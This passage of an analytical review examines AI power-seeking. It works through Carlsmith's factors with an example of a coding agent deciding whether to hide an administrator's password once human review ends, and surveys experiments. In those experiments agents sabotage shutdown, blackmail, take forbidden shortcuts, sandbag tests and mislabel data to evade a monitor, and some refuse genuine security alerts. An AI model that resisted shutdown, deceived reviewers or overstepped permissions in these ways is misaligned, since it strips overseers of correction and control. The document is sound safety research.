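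A low rating for directness of impact doesn't remove the opportunity either. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent whose deployer has blocked a certain action. The agent emails someone outside the company, persuades them to take the action, and hides the result from its user. The agent's impact is indirect, as the low rating implies, but the person who takes the action is unknowingly working for the agent. This route is plausible because some models are already more persuasive in text than champion debaters.

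*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to rate something closer to motive. It divides agency into independent operation, preference rigidity and goal persistence, and proposes measuring and controlling agency through a model's internal representations. It also suggests field-specific limits on agency and insurance priced by agency. Separating the three is useful because an agent could operate independently without holding rigidly to any preference. But an agent that held rigidly to the bank's own instructions could presumably score highly on all three, so an assessor would still need to know which preferences were rigid.

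### The best attempt and the best alternative

Carlsmith simplifies an AI's decision about whether to seek power to a choice between its best plan for gaining power in a way its designers did not intend and its best alternative. In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Five factors determine whether the theft makes sense to her.

| Factor | What it measures | In the employee's case |
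|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best alternative is | How happy she is with her job and salary |
| Chance of success | How likely the attempt is to work | About 50% |
| Ambition | How much the agent values what it would gain | How much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend in hiding |
| Inhibition | How much the agent dislikes what it would have to do | Her reluctance to lie and steal |
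| Failure aversion | How much the agent dislikes trying and failing | Her fear of the company or the police catching her |

The argument that power is useful for many goals supports only one of these factors, ambition. Almost anyone could find a use for $10 million, but most employees don't rob their employers, partly because of the other four factors.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. Suppose the bank's coding agent is considering whether to hide a copy of an administrator's password so that it can keep using the bank's servers after the bank withdraws its access. Doing its work as normal is worth 10 to the agent, and getting caught is worth −20. Lasting access is worth 16, but the agent's dislike of the deceit involved reduces this by 5, so success is worth 11 overall.

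Let $A$ be the value of the alternative, $S$ the value of success net of inhibition, $F$ the value of failure and $p$ the chance of success. The attempt is better than the alternative if

$$pS + (1-p)F > A.$$

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

$$p > \frac{A - F}{S - F}.$$

With these numbers, the threshold is (10 + 20)/(11 + 20) = 30/31, or about 97%. Success is only slightly better than the alternative and failure is much worse, so the agent should try only if it is almost sure to succeed. If lasting access were worth 44 to the agent instead of 16, success would be worth 39 and the threshold would be 30/59, or about 51%. If success were worth 10 or less, the agent should never try, because even certain success would be no better than the alternative.

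Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs calculate like this or have consistent values, only that they give more weight to what they think is more likely. The factors may also be hard to separate. For instance, a person may refuse to steal because they don't want to be greedy, and whether an act is greedy depends on what else the person could have done.

### What removing human approval changes

Suppose a programmer reviews every command the coding agent runs, and the agent would have a 40% chance of hiding the password. The bank then ends the reviews to save time, and the chance rises to 80%. The table gives the expected value of the attempt for three agents that differ only in how much they value lasting access. The alternative is still worth 10 to each of them.

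| Value of lasting access | Value of success, net of inhibition | Attempt with review | Attempt without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −14.0 | −8.0 |
| 16 | 11 | −7.6 | 4.8 |
| 44 | 39 | 3.6 | 27.2 |

Only the third agent changes its behaviour. Review was the only thing stopping it from seeking power, so ending the reviews causes it to start. The first two agents behave as before, although an assessor would raise all three agents' ratings for directness of impact by the same amount.

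The effect of ending the reviews on the agent's chance of success depends on how good the reviews were. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user who has many decisions to approve has less time to think about each one. If the programmer had been approving nearly everything, ending the reviews would raise the ratings a lot but the agent's chance of success very little.

Ending the reviews can also affect the other factors. Part of the agent's inhibition might have been a reluctance to deceive the reviewer. With no reviewer to deceive, the deceit might count against the plan by 1 instead of 5, which would lower the second agent's threshold from 97% to about 86%. This would happen because the plan involved less lying, even though the agent's attitude to lying stayed the same.

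More permission can also make power-seeking less attractive. If the bank gives the agent standing administrator rights, the agent has less to gain from a stolen password, and its ordinary work may go better because it no longer has to wait for anyone. If this raised the value of not stealing the password from 10 to 12 while the value of a successful theft stayed at 11, the second agent would have no reason to steal it, however likely the theft was to succeed.

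Ending the bank's reviews can't make an agent want power. The first agent has no use for lasting access, and no combination of settings would give it a reason to steal a password to get it. Carlsmith distinguishes between "option control", which shapes what an AI can do and what would follow from its actions, and "motivation control", which shapes what it wants. Human approval is a form of option control. He notes that societies use both kinds of control against crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

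Reliability is a less clear case than permission. A developer may make a model reliable by training it on long tasks, and training, unlike a change to a permission setting, can change the model's goals. Carlsmith thinks developers who want AIs to do difficult jobs alone are already aiming for planning, coherent execution and concern for outcomes. So training that gives a model a high rating for independent execution could also give it some ambition.

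### Shorter time horizons

The second and third agents could have exactly the same tastes and differ only in how far ahead they care about outcomes. Suppose the hidden password is too risky to use for the first eight days, and each day of access after that is worth 2. If an agent cares about what happens up to $H$ days from now, the value of lasting access is

$$V = 2 \times \max(0,\ H - 8).$$

Keeping the other values fixed gives these thresholds:

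| Time horizon | Value of lasting access | Value of success, net of inhibition | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 44 | 39 | About 51% |
| 16 days | 16 | 11 | About 97% |
| 15 days | 14 | 9 | None is high enough |
| 8 days or less | 0 | −5 | None is high enough |

A difference of one day can determine whether an attempt is worthwhile at good enough odds or not worthwhile at any odds. At eight days, the agent gains nothing from the attempt because it stops caring about outcomes before it can use the password.

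A short horizon can also make an agent bolder, because it ignores any punishment that would come after that horizon. If getting caught were worth 0 to the agent with the 16-day horizon, its threshold would fall from 97% to about 91%. An agent with an 8-day horizon would still have nothing to gain, so removing the punishment would make no difference.

If the agent could use the password immediately, an eight-day horizon would be enough to make access worth 16. Limiting an agent to short-term goals therefore works best against power that takes a long time to gain, such as control of a company.

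Neither independent execution nor directness of impact measures this horizon. A smoke alarm runs unattended for years but has no goals, while an agent that a programmer supervises closely might care about the distant future. The jobs people delegate may still create some link between these properties and the horizon. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want AIs to do are too short to encourage gaining power on a large scale, but that helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio probably requires a longer horizon. He doesn't see a strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future, since few customers want an AI that tries to make them as much money as possible over all time.

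### What the power-seeking theorems count

Ambition was an assumption in the calculations so far. Several researchers have tried to prove that most possible goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its state. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always makes the best choice for its reward function.

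They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best total reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

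Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in the state or move to one other and stay there, the state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can move freely among $n$ states and stay in any of them, the power is $n/(n+1)$. Each additional option raises power by less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17 and the eleventh adds less than 0.01.

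Turner and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will tend to keep its options open. In outline, suppose that going right gives the agent the same options as going left, but with different states, and perhaps some extra options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour going right as favour going left. A related result shows that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is shut down can never reach another state.

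A small case shows where such results come from. An agent can allow its shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and then choose freely among three other outcomes. The agent's utilities for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the four, and the best is among the three with probability

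$$\frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%.$$

Three-quarters of such agents would avoid shutdown, whatever the shape of the distribution, because four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of them give shutdown the highest value. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also proves a fraction of at least three-quarters, for a toy environment in which the earlier theorems guaranteed only half. It adds that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps one reward function in a million, because a living player can reach far more states.

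The 75% is how often avoiding shutdown is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and avoiding shutdown costs the agent an amount $c$. The best of the three outcomes then has to beat shutdown by more than $c$, which happens with probability

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

A penalty of 0.25 for avoiding shutdown reduces the share of agents that would avoid it from 75% to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to about 27%. Inhibition and the risk of failure are penalties of this kind, so even for random goals, the share depends on the factors in Carlsmith's comparison.

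The incentive to seek power also depends on the agent's time horizon. At a discount rate of 0, only the agent's next reward counts. Turner and colleagues observe that in this case, if all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, two branches are equally likely to be optimal, no matter how many options each leads to later.

### Possible goals and trained systems

The 75% is a proportion of possible goals. It would be the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if the system got its goals by a process like drawing utilities at random, and developers don't choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems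 also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it.

Thorstad illustrates the objection with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime. But he could not easily have ended up with any of those rearranged values, and listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He argues that an AI that can learn values and is trained in reasonably well-chosen environments may be in the same position.

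The count also depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the small case had nine Dreamland states instead of one shutdown state, the best of the twelve outcomes would be in Dreamland 75% of the time, so most random agents would choose to go there.

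Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the threat by telling agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and so wouldn't be drawn to Dreamland by their number. That seems right, but the same could be true of some of the outcomes open to an agent that stays on, so counting outcomes is not enough without knowing which differences the agent cares about.

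The theorems still have some use. If training leaves part of a system's goals to chance, the large share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is a reason for concern. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent had power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. But the theorems don't show how much training leaves to chance.

### From useful to pursued

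Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name "instrumental convergence":

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

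Goal Realization is a claim about goals, while Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, which usually have several goals. Thorstad has many uses for money, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the worked example, Goal Realization means that lasting access has some positive value to the agent. Goal Pursuit means that trying to get access is better than the alternative once the agent accounts for everything else it cares about. The agent that valued access at 16 satisfies Goal Realization, but is a counterexample to Goal Pursuit if its chance of success is below 97%.

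The third claim is even stronger because it concerns how much power the agent seeks. Most people want a salary, fewer would rob a bank to get more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The result about shutdown best supports a different premise, that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist attempts to stop it. Turner and colleagues also define power as only the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. They do conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

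The bank-robbery example is persuasive because Thorstad has the other values he mentions. Whether AIs have them too is an empirical question. He thinks misalignment would have to be extreme to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued human tea-drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned but would pose little threat. As evidence that current systems aren't so extreme, he reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could give the right answer, which is an advance on systems that pursue a crude formula, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do given the opportunity.

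### Leaving less to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that protect its desires from change, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance.

The second bias is less obvious, so consider a small example. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and its utilities are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be very high than a single utility. The coin toss is therefore the best option only 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each of the certain outcomes.

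This matters because gaining power often means leaving more to chance. In comments on a draft of the paper, Gallow considered an agent that could gain power early and use it later. There are more plans of this kind, which makes the best plan more likely to be one of them, but each is less predictable, which makes that less likely. He had no idea which effect would be larger. When critics questioned his probability distribution over desires, he asked which other distribution they had in mind when they said that an agent's desires would probably favour power-seeking.

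According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that taking power from people would keep an agent's options open. It might close some off, because there would be fewer other agents to interact with. For example, a trader who drove every customer out of business would have more of the market but could no longer sell to anyone.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's limited defence of instrumental convergence assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and faces a finite series of choices. The agent's goals are random in a weaker sense than in the small case. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent.

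In this setting, an agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to choose it. Gallow had warned that some definitions of "power" make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. They imply, for example, that an agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance at power that extends its abilities in every direction.

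But real choices usually involve trade-offs, which can make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose a hiring committee has four candidates. One member can veto any one of them, after which the committee picks at random from the other three. A second member can instead raise one candidate's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. Someone who finds only one candidate unacceptable should want the veto, because the second role leaves a 1/6 chance that this candidate is hired. Someone who thinks only one candidate is any good should want the second role, which gives that candidate a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will prefer.

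The problem disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could prefer anything else to it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless it could already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may help us relatively little in predicting what AIs will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more is risky.

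Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from his five factors. If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways, its chance of success would be close to 100%, so failure aversion would hardly matter. It could probably find a method that didn't violate its inhibitions, or violated them only in spirit, although he thinks a good list of prohibitions might block most such methods. Only ambition and satisfaction would be left. The second agent in the worked example, which needed a 97% chance of success, would go ahead, even though success is worth just 1 more to it than the alternative.

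He thinks it is disturbingly plausible, but far from certain, that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI progress were very fast. Other AIs would exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitoring. If several AIs had to cooperate to take over, each might get a smaller share, which would make the attempt less attractive.

Tarsney gives some reasons not to conclude too much even from near-absolute power. An agent might be averse to power-seeking in itself, and then no amount of power is sure to tempt it. One agent can also have more power without others having less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion from the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

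High ratings for independent execution and directness of impact don't indicate that a system could gain near-absolute power. The bank could give its coding agent complete freedom on the payment servers, and the agent would still be far from having such power. How close a system could get depends on its abilities and on how well people and other AIs could resist it. If a company had staff approve everything a very capable system did, the system would have low ratings on both dimensions, even if it could easily deceive the staff.

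## Experiments on agentic settings and power-seeking behaviour

The worked example used agents with made-up preferences, but researchers have also looked for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts in real AI agents, such as resisting shutdown, gaining unauthorised access and hiding their actions. If agenticness ratings predict power-seeking, this behaviour should become more common as the ratings rise.

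### An ideal experiment

The cleanest test would keep the model and task fixed and change one feature of the deployment at a time. Suppose a bank asks its coding agent to fix a slow payment page and leaves an administrator's password in a file that the agent has to read. The bank's rules forbid using the password.

| Feature | Lower setting | Higher setting | Rating that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
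| Tools | Can edit a copy of the code | Can also run commands on the live servers | Efficacy |
| Human approval | A programmer approves each command | Commands run at once | Directness of impact |
| Task length | One slow page | Forty slow pages | Long-term planning |
| Instructions | Add an index to this table | Make the page load in under a second | Underspecification |

Every version also needs a twin in which the password is useless, because an agent may try a password out of carelessness. Suppose that ending approval raises the share of runs in which the agent tries it from 2% to 6% when the password would help, and from 1% to 5% when it wouldn't. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the useful and useless versions, the change in that gap is

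$$\Delta_{\text{no approval}} - \Delta_{\text{approval}} = (6 - 5) - (2 - 1) = 0.$$

The agent now tries the password more often, but the usefulness of the password makes no more difference to it than before.

The researchers would have to count attempts, since a programmer who rejects a command stops it without changing what the agent tried to do. They would also need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of $p_1$ to a rate of $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

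$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. That is about 585 runs per setting for a rise from 2% to 5%, and about 3,800 for a rise from 2% to 3%. No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Evidence up to 2025

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong theoretical arguments that some AI systems would seek power, but no public example of a system doing so because of misaligned goals. Language models had said they were willing to acquire resources, but they might only have been imitating their training text. Hadshar thought it plausible that systems were not yet capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, power-seeking should have appeared as agents improved.

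Power-seeking behaviour had begun to appear by the end of 2024, often in forms that were hard to interpret. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meinke and colleagues observed agents that year disabling oversight and copying themselves to another server before a scheduled shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes tests from 2025 in which models working through maths problems were asked partway through to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later published a longer version of this work. Zhang and colleagues report that firmer instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage in most models but did not end it, and that the position of the instruction in the prompt also affected the rate. Telling a model that it would never run again raised sabotage modestly, but only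 in models that already resisted.

Ambiguous instructions may account for much of this resistance to shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that reached this conclusion. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown might resist only because it prioritises the first instruction. It would then meet few of Carlsmith's conditions, because it wouldn't need any idea of what staying on would let it do later.

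Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies, where some learned from emails that the company planned to replace them. Zhang and colleagues report that either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough to produce harmful actions. Some models blackmailed people or leaked documents. Instructions forbidding this reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it, so ambiguity is a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown tests.

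Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been performing for its testers, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, so something else in the model's reasoning could have produced both the belief and the blackmail. A model can also play a dramatic role without mentioning a test.

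These results can't show whether systems with higher agenticness ratings seek more power, because threats and wording don't affect the ratings. The largest review of the period, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question either. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They assessed eight properties separately, including agency and self-preservation, but did not examine whether systems with more agency were more inclined to preserve themselves. They defined agency by autonomy, goal complexity and generality, which are three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales. None of the 19 studies scored highly for how well its results would carry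 over to real deployments.

### Permission, vague rules and blocked routes

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closest to the ideal design. They gave ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can cut back services or request an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown controls or submitting a job from a more privileged account.

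Each job had eight versions, most of which differed from the first in one respect. Every model attempted every version three times, for 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all. The counts below follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, and someone is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
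| Rules vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, success critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, success critical, existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Giving the agent permission to take shortcuts roughly quadrupled their use. Of the changes tested, this one most resembles a higher autonomy rating, but the increase is not misaligned behaviour because an agent that takes a permitted shortcut is following the rules.

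The comparison between the two permitted versions is more informative. Shortcut use fell by 7.6 points when the shortcut stopped being useful, so the models' choices depended on what it would achieve. This is modest evidence for the kind of planning that strategic awareness requires, though the resource was usually something like a budget transfer. It is not evidence of interest in power beyond the task. A transcript review found that in 83 of the 86 runs with a shortcut, the shortcut served the assigned task, and in 74 of those 83 the agent had tried the official route first.

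Ambiguity can't explain the largest effect, because the rules still forbade the shortcut when the official route was blocked. In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set the limits, before it acted. Suspicion of a test also seems a poor explanation, since models clearly mentioned a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts. However, they may suspect one without writing it down.

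In a small follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The behaviour therefore seems easy to reduce, and the models may have persisted partly because they had no acceptable way to report failure.

The choice of model mattered more than most settings. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, although they had the same tools and permissions.

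### More freedom and higher stakes

Zhang and colleagues directly varied how much freedom an agent has. In their scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent finds faults in its own dose checks and has to report them, knowing the report will lead to its deactivation. Twelve scenarios start with eight pressures set high, and each scenario has eight variants, each lowering one pressure. One of the pressures is "autonomy", how much freedom the agent has over how it works.

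When every pressure was high, agents tried to protect themselves in 30% of episodes, and in 24% of episodes they did so and the step the person wanted never happened. Lowering autonomy significantly reduced the second figure. Varying autonomy is probably the closest these experiments come to a controlled test of a rated dimension, and power-related behaviour rose with autonomy.

Giving agents less freedom cut the share of episodes in which they resisted and cited their task from about 12% to 6%, but did not change the share in which they cited their own fate. When agents faced a restriction instead of deletion, the share citing their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share citing the task stayed at 12%. More freedom therefore seems to have made agents more likely to resist for the sake of their task, but not out of concern for themselves.

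A stated reason may not be the real one, so Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differ only in who the decision leaves worse off.

| Decision | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabel transcripts that will train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
| Fail a knowledge test on purpose | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
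| Resist uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 54% if the memory also holds a free clinic's only notes | 10% if it does not |
| Resist a cost cut | 51% if it would remove the agent | 64% if it would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two pairs are hard to explain by task completion alone, since the agents misbehaved more when their own future was at stake. In the other two, concern for other people or for the work had at least as much effect. Role-play could contribute to either pattern, because a model given a story about a threatened AI may act like one. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation changed their behaviour little, from 68% to 60%, so they probably didn't misbehave mainly because they suspected a test.

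Across all 142 scenarios and 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was highest, at 69%, when they were asked to give up access or computing power, which are central examples of power in Carlsmith's sense. But the 26.4% includes mild cases and some debatable ones. In 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, the model handed the decision back to the person, as many banks would want an agent to do. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision.

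The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models received the same tools and authority, so a rating based on permissions would be the same for both. A rating based on ability would presumably be higher for Gemini 4 Argon, the newer model. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show that greater ability doesn't always come with more self-preservation.

### Telling a model that it is a powerful agent

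The wording of a prompt can change an agent's behaviour without changing its abilities or permissions. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended its own replacement. An automated investigator edited the prompt to find the cause of the misbehaviour. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%, and removing descriptions of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage further.

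According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Hopman and colleagues (2026) similarly observed little scheming under realistic conditions but a strong response to prompt text that encouraged agency. Role-play is a natural explanation, since many stories feature a powerful AI that turns on its makers. A model might also treat such text as permission to take more initiative. Either way, a company could make its agent more dangerous by describing it in grander terms in the prompt, without changing its agenticness ratings.

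### Warnings about oversight and longer tasks

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models ordinary system administration work, such as creating a user account or finding a process that was slowing down a computer. Each model did ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. A separate AI judged whether the model had taken more access or resources than the task required.

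| Condition | Tasks flagged as power-seeking |
|---|---|
| No threat or warning | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination for poor results | 1.00% |
| Warning that people would review the work for shortcuts | 2.14% |
| Both | 2.14% |

These rates are low, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The judge could recognise power-seeking, since it flagged every run in which the researchers had told a model to seek power. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of the 51 tasks it flagged. The corrected rate was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 5.56%, but that model often started its next job before anyone asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its apparent power-seeking to hallucination, meaning that it made up instructions.

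The warning did not reduce power-seeking, which is consistent with the other experiments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that watching the agent made no clear difference, and Zhang and colleagues found that the social consequences of getting caught made no significant difference. Human approval may still be useful, because a person who has to approve a command can stop it even if a warning doesn't discourage the agent.

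Task length seemed to matter. Models took more than they needed in 1.0% of the tasks they finished within five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so the difficulty of particular tasks can't fully explain it.

But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to overstep. Suppose the short tasks averaged four turns and the chance of overstepping was the same on every turn. Then a task of 18 turns would have a rate of

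$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{18/4} \approx 4.4\%,$$

so about half of the observed rate could come from the number of turns alone. The researchers also did not assign the number of turns. A model that was already confused or stuck would take longer, and the same confusion could lead it to grab permissions it did not need. This is evidence that long runs deserve more monitoring, but not that making a task longer gives a model an interest in power.

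Some models also refused to stop work after a genuine security alert. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts because it took them for attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for better proof. The models' explanations suggest that they were too suspicious of the message, though an assessor who saw only the refusals might report shutdown resistance. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 also went back to repair earlier tasks to keep its pass rate above the limit. It said openly that it was doing so, and most employers would tolerate this form of self-preservation.

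### Long-term goals and training

Adding a goal had the largest effect in any of these experiments. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested when agents would pursue an objective covertly. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of covert pursuit to between 74% and 81% in four models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This result is relevant to two of Carlsmith's motivation conditions, concern for outcomes and an adequate time horizon. It is also consistent with the calculation in which an agent with a longer horizon gained more from a stolen password.

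However, a model that schemes for a goal in its instructions may be obeying them too zealously. The result shows what such models do once they have a long-term goal, not that they would form one on their own. These four models are also old, and the 2026 models that never took a shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiments might respond differently.

Training is another way a model could come to value power. He et al. (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-replication and pretending to be aligned. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive training checkpoints of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on these tasks.

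| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| Later in reinforcement learning (step 800) | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, for example in mathematics. The rate ended below where it started, and the final drop was statistically significant. It should have kept rising if practice at reaching goals steadily made the model more inclined to seek power. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell overall, starting at 35.5% and ending at 22.4%.

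The peak is less certain than the fall, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200 but on 88% at the end. The test also measures what a model writes rather than what it does, so it can't distinguish a model that intends to evade shutdown from one that is only willing to write about it. Alparslan and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to this family of models and this benchmark.

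The table below collects the experiments. The fourth column gives the conditions from Carlsmith's list that each result is most relevant to.

| Experiment | What changed | Result | Conditions it bears on | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown tests (2025) | Wording of the instructions | Some models sabotaged shutdown; firmer instructions reduced this | Problematic objectives | Ambiguity, task completion |
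| *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) | Threats and goal conflicts | Blackmail and leaks, less often when the model stated it was a test | Consideration of power-seeking options | Role-play |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Permission, rules, usefulness, official route | 5.1% overall; 17.6% with the route blocked | Strategic awareness, incentives | Task completion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Freedom, stakes and six other pressures | 26.4% overall; less freedom reduced blocked outcomes | Incentives, concern for outcomes | Role-play, concern for the task |
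| *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* | Phrases in the prompt | 6.2% fell to 0.2% without the threat | Consideration of power-seeking options | Role-play, overeagerness |
| Azarm and colleagues | Threat of termination, warning of review | About 0–6% per model; little effect | Incentives | Hallucination, more turns |
| *SchemeArena* | Explicit long-term goal | 74–81% with the goal | Concern for outcomes, time horizon | Obedience to the prompt |
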